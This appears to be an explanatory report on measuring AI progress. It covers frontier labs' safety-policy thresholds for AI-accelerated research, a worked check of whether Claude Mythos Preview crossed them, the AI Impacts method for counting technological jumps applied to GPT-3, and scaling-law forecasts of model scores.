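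A company could also delay announcing a model to stay under a limit. If the limit is five times a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a model that gains 21 points in 92 days exceeds it, at 5.1 times the baseline. If the company announces the same model ten days later, the ratio falls to 4.6. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to measure capabilities before release to prevent this.

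Including or excluding unreleased models can by itself change the result. An analyst who looked only at Anthropic's public models in April 2026 would have seen Opus 4.7 almost exactly on the trend line and concluded that nothing had changed. Mythos Preview, which was not public, was well above the line.

One reason to count unreleased models is that any acceleration caused by AI should appear in them first. However, outsiders can rarely test them, and the company decides which results to publish. The analyst should at least treat old and new models alike. If the older models are dated by release and the new one is dated while it is still internal, the new model will look earlier for a reason unrelated to the pace of research.

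### How safety policies define the baseline

Three of the leading companies have safety policies that refer to a faster pace of AI progress, and each defines normal progress differently.

Anthropic's limit is a doubling of the pace of progress that AI could plausibly explain. Earlier versions of its policy described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that readers could have taken this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and that since version 3.1 the policy has made clear that it means a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because research also depends on computing power.

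By version 3.2, the baseline had become the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". This rate is harder to check than a historical window because nobody can observe it. Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved with its present staff and computers but without much help from AI. If more computing power alone would have sped things up, the baseline rises and the same progress exceeds it by less. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold, and later concluded the same about Claude Opus 5.

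OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its critical level at a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks for a generation in 2024. At the critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

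That figure depends on which dates mark a generation. A fifth of the seven months between o1-preview and o3 is about six weeks, but counting from the full version of o1, released in December 2024, gives just under four weeks. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the lack of any definition of a generational improvement or of "several months", and proposes that companies instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. A fixed level like this needs no baseline, but it is far beyond what METR can measure reliably. The definition may change anyway, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

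Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to a model that has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't define "substantially" or state which years count as historical. Google says it may use information about its own research progress as well as test results to judge how close a model is to this level.

Anterola and colleagues put these thresholds on one scale by calculating how much progress each adds above the trend. Let *r* be the baseline pace in points a year. A year at 2*r* adds (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r* points, and *m* months at 5*r* add (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12 = *rm*/3 points. The two are equal when *m* is 3, so Anthropic's doubling for a year and OpenAI's fivefold pace for three months produce the same extra progress.

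This holds only if both companies start from the same *r*, and Epoch AI's figures suggest they may not. If the pace was 8 points a year before 2024 and 15 during 2024, the extra progress would be 8 points under Anthropic's older window and 15 under OpenAI's.

The paper proposes five times the trend, sustained for at least three months, as the common minimum because Google's vaguer wording is compatible with it. Any company could still adopt a stricter limit.

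### Why the window must stay fixed

Suppose a company's pace starts at 10 points a year and rises by 30% every year.

| Years since the start | Pace (points a year) | Ratio to the previous year | Ratio to the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 37 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 63 | 1.3 | 6.3 |

If the pace grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, comparing it with the previous year always gives 1.3, while comparing it with the starting year shows a doubling by year 3 and a fivefold increase by year 7. Updating the baseline each year therefore hides the acceleration, which is why Anterola and colleagues require a fixed window.

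Anthropic's method does not fully avoid the problem. It places the possible bend at each of the three models before the latest release, so the baseline grows as new models come out. After enough releases, Mythos Preview could be part of the baseline for its successors.

A fixed window has drawbacks too. As the index adds new benchmarks, analysts have to check that the old slope is still comparable with newer ones. Computing power also grows, so a company may eventually reach five times its 2024 pace without any help from AI.

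### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the line?

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Mythos Preview using scores from Anthropic's index. They define a company's recent rate as the rise in score between two of its record-setting models divided by the time between their releases. A model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two models came out at least three months apart. If the previous record-setting model came out less than three months earlier, the analyst uses an older one.

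The baseline is the slope between Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 357 days later and scored 138. That gives 16 ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year. To cross the threshold, a model would have to gain at least 20.4 points in three months.

Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had scored 152 only 61 days earlier, so the three-month rule requires a comparison with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. The rise is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the baseline. To reach five times the baseline over that period, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points. Without the rule, the comparison is with Opus 4.6, and the rise is 9 points in 61 days, or 53.9 points a year, which is 3.3 times the baseline.

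The result depends on the baseline slope, and other slopes are also reasonable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's two-part fit gave a slope of 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6. A later Anthropic fit over the same period gave 13.6.

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio since Opus 4.5 | Ratio since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
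| Anthropic's two-part fit | 15.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic's later fit | 13.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Hypothetical pace before April 2024 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

With Anthropic's slope of 13.6, both ratios rise by about a fifth but stay below five. This calculation combines a slope from one report with scores from another. Anthropic's two slopes also differ, so the company may have changed its data or method between them. The figures of 3.2 and 4.0 are therefore approximate.

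The last row is an illustration that assumes Anthropic's pace rose in April 2024 by the same proportion as the industry record on Epoch AI's index. A baseline from the earlier years would then put Mythos Preview right at the threshold. Anthropic had few models in those years, so the slope would be very uncertain, but the choice of years could clearly change the conclusion.

Two points are also a weak basis for a slope, though the method calls for fitting a trend line to a company's scores. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the chart in Anthropic's system card and warned that they are imprecise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 on the same chart, which lowers the ratio since that model from 3.3 to 2.9. If every score could be off by one point, the ratio could range from 2.1 to 3.4 since Opus 4.5 and from 2.3 to 4.6 since Opus 4.6, so both stay below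 five.

Anthropic's fit gives a higher figure of 67.4 points a year after Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 times the slope before that release. This is probably because the later segment starts from the fitted trend rather than from Opus 4.6's own score.

All of these ratios are above Anthropic's factor of two, so falling short of the paper's minimum doesn't settle whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. That also depends on how long the faster pace lasts. After 134 days, Mythos Preview was 10 points above where the baseline of 16.4 points a year would have put it. Doubling the pace for a full year would add 16.4 points.

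Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that a better harness, or more computing power while answering, could raise older models' scores and so change the baseline. The rule is backward-looking, since Anthropic made the gains in Mythos Preview before the model could help with research. A high ratio does not show that AI caused the acceleration, so they suggest checking whether progress on benchmarks of AI research skill has sped up too, and whether the company used unusually large amounts of computing power. If the cause remained unclear, they would still favour extra safety measures, because faster progress brings forward the risks from hacking and biological weapons.

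## Expressing a jump as years of progress, with GPT-3 as the example

Ratios like those for Claude Mythos Preview compare one pace with another. Analysts can also express a jump in years of progress, meaning how many years earlier a result arrived than the old pace implied. AI Impacts used this unit in its survey of historical technologies, and people later used it to debate whether GPT-3 was a leap.

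### The formula

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. Take the rate at which the measure had been improving, divide the new gain by that rate, and subtract the time that passed since the previous record:

years of progress = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − Δ*t*.

Here *x*₀ is the previous record, *x*₁ is the new one, *r* is the past rate per year, and Δ*t* is the number of years between the two records. In the worked example, the previous record was 600 units five years ago, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but only five years had passed, so the development came 95 years early. Equivalently, the trend line had reached 610 units by then, and the remaining 190 units would take 95 years at 2 units a year.

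Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up to the trend after a long quiet period doesn't count as a jump. If nobody improves a measure for a century and someone then makes a century's expected progress at once, the formula gives a jump of zero years.

For a measure that grows by a constant percentage, the gain has to be in logarithms:

years of progress = ln(*x*₁ / *x*₀) / *g* − Δ*t*,

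where *g* is the yearly growth in ln *x*. The choice between the two versions can change the result a lot. Suppose the measure in the example had stood at 500 fifty years before it reached 600. A straight line through those two points rises by 2 units a year and gives 95 years. An exponential curve through the same two points grows by about 0.36% a year and gives 74.

### Where the past rate comes from

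AI Impacts chose a stretch of the record and used the average rate between its first and last points, rather than a line of best fit. It also chose the shape of the curve by judgement. It treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

After one unusually large gain, AI Impacts still compared the next record with the old rate, and it started a new, faster trend only after two such gains in a row. A lasting rise in the rate of progress can therefore appear in its data as one or two jumps. For example, the record temperature for superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when, in 1987, a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised it from roughly 30 kelvin to over 90. AI Impacts counts that as 140 years of progress. Afterwards the record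 rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same gain would take only about ten years.

AI Impacts did not calculate a jump for any point with fewer than two earlier points, because there would be no past rate to compare it with. Two points are enough to calculate a rate, but an error in either one directly affects it.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

A jump is "moderate" if it is worth between 10 and 100 years of progress and "large" if it is worth 100 or more. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The jump in book production is not robust because the data points are noisy and mostly a century apart, so a point a hundred years ahead of the curve is unremarkable.

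Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that ten events each caused a large, robust jump in at least one measure. Another five caused moderate robust jumps, and 48 caused jumps that were not robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
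| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
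| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 mph, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. The first aircraft with enough range averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

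The number of years a jump represents can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and came about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships that Grace used as a baseline were growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, and even a far larger ship could not have been much earlier, because the curve implied arbitrarily large ships about a decade later.

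In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is some evidence that the rate of progress will change too.

### Why the survey gives no base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large, robust jump. That share is not a good estimate of the chance that a new trend, such as one in AI, will contain one, because of how the researchers chose the trends. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had easy-to-find data, leaving about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

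AI Impacts had a sensible reason for searching this way, because it wanted to learn how hard large jumps are to find and what surrounds them. It also avoided measures that would contain jumps for trivial reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. Still, it describes its figures as only a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump.

Nuño Sempere, who had separately investigated jumps in ship size, tried to estimate a base rate for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, because its editors presumably hadn't selected for jumps. Relying mostly on the technologies' Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

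Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test for a large, robust jump. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. Among technologies with a big jump, the jump came after an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and so about 0.1% a year for any given technology.

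His list is much closer to a random sample than the 38 trends are, but his judgements are looser, and he admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. AI Impacts had already studied seven technologies that he rated as plausibly having a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three of them. His guess of a third therefore looks about right, though seven cases can't establish much. Even if every judgement were correct, a sample of 50 would leave the 24% uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%.

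Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump in AI to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. Others disputed that GPT-3 was a jump.

### GPT-3 measured by loss

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who was writing forecasting questions about AI, posted a chart of the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text long used to test language models. GPT-3 produced the last drop on the chart. Barnett thought the jump was real but unremarkable, equal to one or two years of progress at the usual rate, and said that charts for other language tasks looked much the same.

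He read the figure off the chart and gave no margin of error, but three published scores allow a rough check. A strong neural network from September 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4 on this text. GPT-2 had 35.8 in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 20.5 in May 2020. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the three losses are 4.36, 3.58 and 3.02. Loss fell by 0.78 in the 4.4 years up to GPT-2, or about 0.18 a year. GPT-3 lowered it by another 0.56, which is 3.1 years of progress at that rate. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, so it was about 1.9 years early, near the top of Barnett's range.

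A straight line through the perplexities themselves gives only four months of progress, but it is a poor baseline because it reaches zero in late 2022 and perplexity can't go below 1.

The past rate also depends on just two models, whose results aren't quite comparable. The 2014 network was trained on the Penn Treebank, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on internet text, so the Treebank was a new kind of text for them. Part of the progress on the chart therefore comes from a change in how researchers trained and tested models. The estimate of one to two years is plausible, but it should have a wide margin of error.

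### GPT-3 measured by size and training compute

GPT-3's size seems a more promising place to look for a break. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in early 2019, Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion about four months after that. The record size had been growing elevenfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold increase from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 would have taken 11 or 12 months, so GPT-3 came seven or eight months early.

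A linear baseline gives a very different answer from the same three numbers. The record had risen by 15.5 billion parameters in a year, so at that rate GPT-3's extra 158 billion would have taken about ten years. The exponential baseline is better because model sizes had been multiplying.

Measured by training compute, GPT-3 was instead at least 20 months late. In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs in all of AI. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, says the compute in these runs doubled every three months, while *On AI and Compute* gives 3.5 months. Even at the slower rate, the record should have doubled almost seven times by GPT-3's release two years later. But *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) adds estimates for later training runs to OpenAI's chart and finds that the trend ended at about the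 time OpenAI published it. The record did not double even once between 2018 and 2021.

| Measure | Baseline | Curve | GPT-3's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank perplexity | 2014 network to GPT-2 | Exponential | 1.9 years early |
| Penn Treebank perplexity | 2014 network to GPT-2 | Linear | 4 months early |
| Parameters | GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | Exponential | 7 to 8 months early |
| Parameters | GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | Linear | About 10 years early |
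| Training compute | OpenAI's 2018 trend for all of AI | Exponential | At least 20 months late |

GPT-3's position below OpenAI's compute trend shows only that the spending trend behind it had stopped. OpenAI's trend ended with versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, on which DeepMind had used far more compute than anyone else was using on a single system. If those models were themselves above the trend, OpenAI's slope was too steep. The slope would also have been hard to sustain. *On AI and Compute* relays Ryan Carey's argument that the compute in these projects was growing 4 to 12 times faster than the compute a dollar buys, so most of the trend came from companies spending more. To be on the line by early 2021, a company would have needed about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost perhaps $200 million to $1.5 billion.

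People also disagreed about whether a jump counts if a company simply paid for it. OpenAI had fitted a scaling law and trained a larger model to test it. The law held, so on one view there was no technological discontinuity. But several jumps in the AI Impacts survey also followed a surge in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and nuclear weapons are still the survey's clearest case. The formula gives only how early a result came, so the analyst should count the jump first and look for its cause separately.

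### Christiano and Yudkowsky on GPT-3

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether GPT-3 was consistent with smooth progress. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, so AI's effects on the economy will build up over years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the most important change to be abrupt, and responded to the essay point by point.

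Yudkowsky's evidence from GPT-3 was that many abilities seemed to appear all at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also thought that people convinced by arguments for smooth progress were caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His deeper argument was that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. Looking back, one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but this doesn't help if nobody knew beforehand where the threshold was.

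Christiano replied that models get better continuously as companies scale them up, and that the first version usually comes out while it is still too weak to matter much. For example, he expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code, to rise quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double every year. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump of a few years, but attributed it to the move from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He thought such jumps are rarer in fields where many companies already spend heavily, because they have already made the easy gains.

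He also objected that Yudkowsky was claiming credit for surprises he hadn't predicted. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex's technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. An expectation that wide fits any outcome for Codex, so neither smooth nor jumpy progress would be much evidence for it.

In the comments on the exchange, the essayist Gwern argued that perplexity, which Barnett's chart tracked, was the wrong measure. He said GPT-3 mattered because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and no one had been able to tell from a perplexity chart at what score this ability would appear. He challenged Barnett to name someone who had predicted in 2018 what models of GPT-2's and GPT-3's size would be able to do. Barnett could not, but he replied that people who extrapolate trends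 expect old trends to continue, and that a missing prediction counts against a view only if the people who held it were making predictions on the subject. He also cited a Google study of chatbots in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were improved almost linearly as perplexity fell.

Transatlantic flight combined a smooth trend with a real jump. Aircraft range grew step by step, and the record speed for crossing the Atlantic leapt once planes could fly the 1,600 miles across. That leap was predictable because the width of the ocean was known. For GPT-3, Barnett could show that the underlying trend was fairly smooth, but nobody knew what level of loss would bring the new skills. Christiano has the better case on the quantities people were measuring, where GPT-3 was at most a couple of years early on any sensible baseline. Yudkowsky and Gwern are right that those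 quantities did not forecast the new skills.

The formula can't settle whether GPT-3's new skills were a discontinuity. If every earlier model scored zero on a task, the past rate of progress is zero, and dividing by it makes any success worth infinitely many years. The same problem arises with revenue, since a product's first sale always follows a period with no sales. To call a new skill a discontinuity, an analyst needs nonzero scores from earlier models, and hardly anyone had collected these for the skills that surprised people most in GPT-3.

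### Why estimates for AI are in months, with an interval

The 10-year and 100-year classes work for ships and explosives, but hardly anything could reach them in a field where the main quantities double several times a year. At one doubling every 3.5 months, ten years is about 34 doublings, so a model would need about 20 billion times the previous record's compute to count as even a moderate jump. During the argument over Sempere's estimate, one participant considered a secret trillion-dollar project in a world where the largest projects cost about $100 million. That is ten thousand times more, but it would still be a jump of just under four years.

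The AI jumps in the survey were small when measured in years of progress. In computer chess, progress was so smooth that Grace calls a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 "eye-catching". AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

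A year of progress also represents more points when progress is faster. On Epoch AI's index, gaining five points took seven and a half months at the pace before April 2024 and takes four months at the pace since. A 2022 model five points above its trend line would therefore look almost twice as far ahead in time as a 2026 model five points above its own.

Small leads need an interval much more than large ones do. If the past rate for explosives were wrong by a factor of two, nuclear weapons would still be 3,500 or 14,000 years early, and the conclusion would be the same. Grace could tolerate many errors in the data because the survey was meant to give a rough picture of very large effects. Similar errors could change the conclusion about a lead of a few months.

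A model that scores 5 points above a trend line rising 15 points a year is four months ahead of the trend. If its score could be wrong by 3 points either way, the lead is between 1.6 and 6.4 months. If the trend's pace could also be anywhere from 12 to 18 points a year, the range widens to 1.3 to 8 months. If the score could be wrong by 6 points, the model might not be ahead.

This simple range gives the extremes the same weight as the middle. A better method is to draw a random score for every model from within its margin of error, refit the trend line, recalculate the lead, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It reflects uncertainty in the old models as well as the new one, which matters when the baseline has only a handful of models. It doesn't reflect the choice of measure or curve, which moved GPT-3 from 20 months late to ten years early,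 so the analyst must still repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices. For these reasons, estimates for Claude Mythos Preview are in months, and they mean little without the interval.

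## Predicting a model's scores from its training compute

Analysts can check whether a model scores as expected for its training compute. They fit a curve of loss or score against compute, using models trained with different amounts of it, and compare the new model with that curve. This method doesn't use release dates, whereas expressing a jump in months or years shows whether a model arrived earlier than the trend over time predicts.

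A model from an unusually large training run will probably score above the trend line over time but close to the curve over compute. A model that scores well above both has benefited from better methods or from compute that the analyst didn't count.

### The power law for loss

Loss is the measure that follows compute most closely. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues fitted the relation as a power law:

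*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05.

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *C*₀ is a constant estimated at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.76.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all the fits of this kind that it surveys. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

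*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) describes how researchers fit such a law. They train several small models of different sizes and record each one's loss during training. The lowest losses at each amount of compute form the compute-efficient frontier. The researchers fit the power law to this frontier and extend it to larger runs. The result depends on the range of compute they choose and which models they include. That paper's range ended at 10²⁰ FLOP, and training GPT-3 took about 3,000 times as much.

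Long extensions can go wrong because loss has a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes assign a low probability to the next word. Many researchers therefore add a constant *c*, the irreducible loss:

*L* = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*.

The table shows the effect of leaving it out. The true values use *a* = 1, *b* = 0.15 and *c* = 1, and an analyst fits a plain power law to the two smallest models.

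| Compute, relative to the smallest model | True loss | Plain power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The analyst expects a loss of 1.06 from the largest model, measures 1.25, and concludes that scaling has stopped working, although the true scaling law never changed.

A scaling law also holds only for one way of training. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model or use more text. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much text. Later researchers recommended smaller models and more text, so a developer who followed their advice could do better than the 2020 formula predicts with no extra compute.

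### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method on a frontier model. Repeating a training run of GPT-4's size with different settings was too expensive, so OpenAI built training software that behaved the same way at every scale and used small runs to forecast the results of the large one.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, by fitting the formula with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

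They also predicted a score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. For a set of problems, they found that

−average of ln(pass rate) ≈ *αC*^(−*k*),

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Suppose a small model's average is 2, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%, and *k* is 0.2. A model with 1,000 times the compute has an average of 2 × 1,000^(−0.2), or 0.50, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 60%.

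OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

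This was a stricter test than most in the field, because OpenAI made the predictions first and extended the curves a long way. But it excluded problems that small models never solve, which are the most relevant to a claim that a larger model made a leap. The formula uses the logarithm of a pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so every model in the fit has to solve every problem at least once. The method therefore can't forecast when a larger model will solve the excluded problems.

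OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which results were hard to predict. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, and is also told how the bet turned out, which is irrelevant. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

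### From loss to benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) names Lukas Finnveden and David Owen among those who extended scaling laws from loss to benchmark scores.

In 2020, Finnveden started with the benchmark results OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), far more than the small ones needed, so their sizes were a poor guide to the accuracy achievable with a given amount of compute. Finnveden instead plotted accuracy against loss, then used a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach each loss.

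He rescaled every score so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the highest score he thought possible. Most of his 11 task categories then improved at similar rates as loss fell. The three exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions people had written to defeat language models, where scores barely moved until the end of the range.

Finnveden extended the other categories with straight lines and with S-shaped curves. He preferred the S-curves because progress should slow near the maximum score, but warned that nobody can tell where an S-curve will flatten without data from beyond its middle. He thought near-perfect scores would more likely than not take 100,000 to a million times more compute.

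In 2023 he compared GPT-4 with his extended curves. GPT-4 scored above the curve on grade-school science questions, below it on reading comprehension and a test of pronouns, and on it for everyday common sense, so on average it was on trend. He had half expected it to do better, because training methods had improved since GPT-3. His check covered only four benchmarks, most of them close to saturation, and relied on an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

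Predicting loss first and then scores is still common. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) also use two steps in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, because they find that power laws for ordinary loss can't accurately model performance on individual tasks.

Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, fitted scores to compute directly. In his 2024 study he used public models from different developers, although they differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The curve is the S-shape that both he and Finnveden used:

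ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *α* + *β* log₁₀ *C*,

where *p* is the rescaled score. Each tenfold increase in compute adds *β* to the log-odds.

The formula can work well within a single family of models. Ruan and colleagues list data for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, which scored 57% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) with 4 billion parameters, 62% with 7 billion and 69% with 14 billion. After a correction for guessing, a line through the 4-billion and 14-billion models gives 78% for the 72-billion model, which scored 77%, but a line through the 4-billion and 7-billion models gives only 72%. Two or three small models are therefore enough to make a forecast, but a model that scores five points above it hasn't necessarily broken a trend.

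Training compute predicts scores much less accurately across model families than within one. Ruan and colleagues estimate training compute as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 58% | 49% |
| Yi-6B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 64% | 16% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 31% | 12% |
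| Llama-3-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66% | 38% |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 70% | 30% |

The two Llama models used similar compute and have similar MMLU scores, though one has almost nine times as many parameters. But BLOOM, a multilingual model, used more than three times the compute of Yi-6B and scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Phi-2 scored higher than Llama-2-70B at programming with one thirty-seventh of the compute. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text generated by other models, and the table doesn't include the compute used to generate it. On a curve fitted across all these families, Phi-2 would look like a leap and BLOOM like a failure, mostly because of their training data.

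### Predicting hard scores from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by using a few capability scores in place of compute. They tested no new training recipes and trained no models. Instead, they gathered the results of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and assumed three relations:

- *S* = *γB*
- *S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*
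- ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *β* · *S* + *α*

*B* is the list of a model's benchmark results, and *S* is a much shorter list of capability scores, each a weighted sum of those results. The weights *γ* come from principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of many measurements that account for most of the variation. The second relation links capability to compute within a model family. Its constants *θ* and *ν* vary by family to allow for differences in developers' efficiency. The third relation predicts the score *p* on a harder task, using the same constants for every family.

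Three capability scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in the benchmark results. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each model family, the first score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. On tasks where others had described abilities as appearing suddenly with scale, predictions from the capability scores had a much smaller mean squared error than predictions from training compute or model size. When they varied the split between small and large models, the capability scores gave clearly better predictions in seven of eight set-ups.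 They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions were reasonably accurate for 20 models released by that September, including one with 405 billion parameters.

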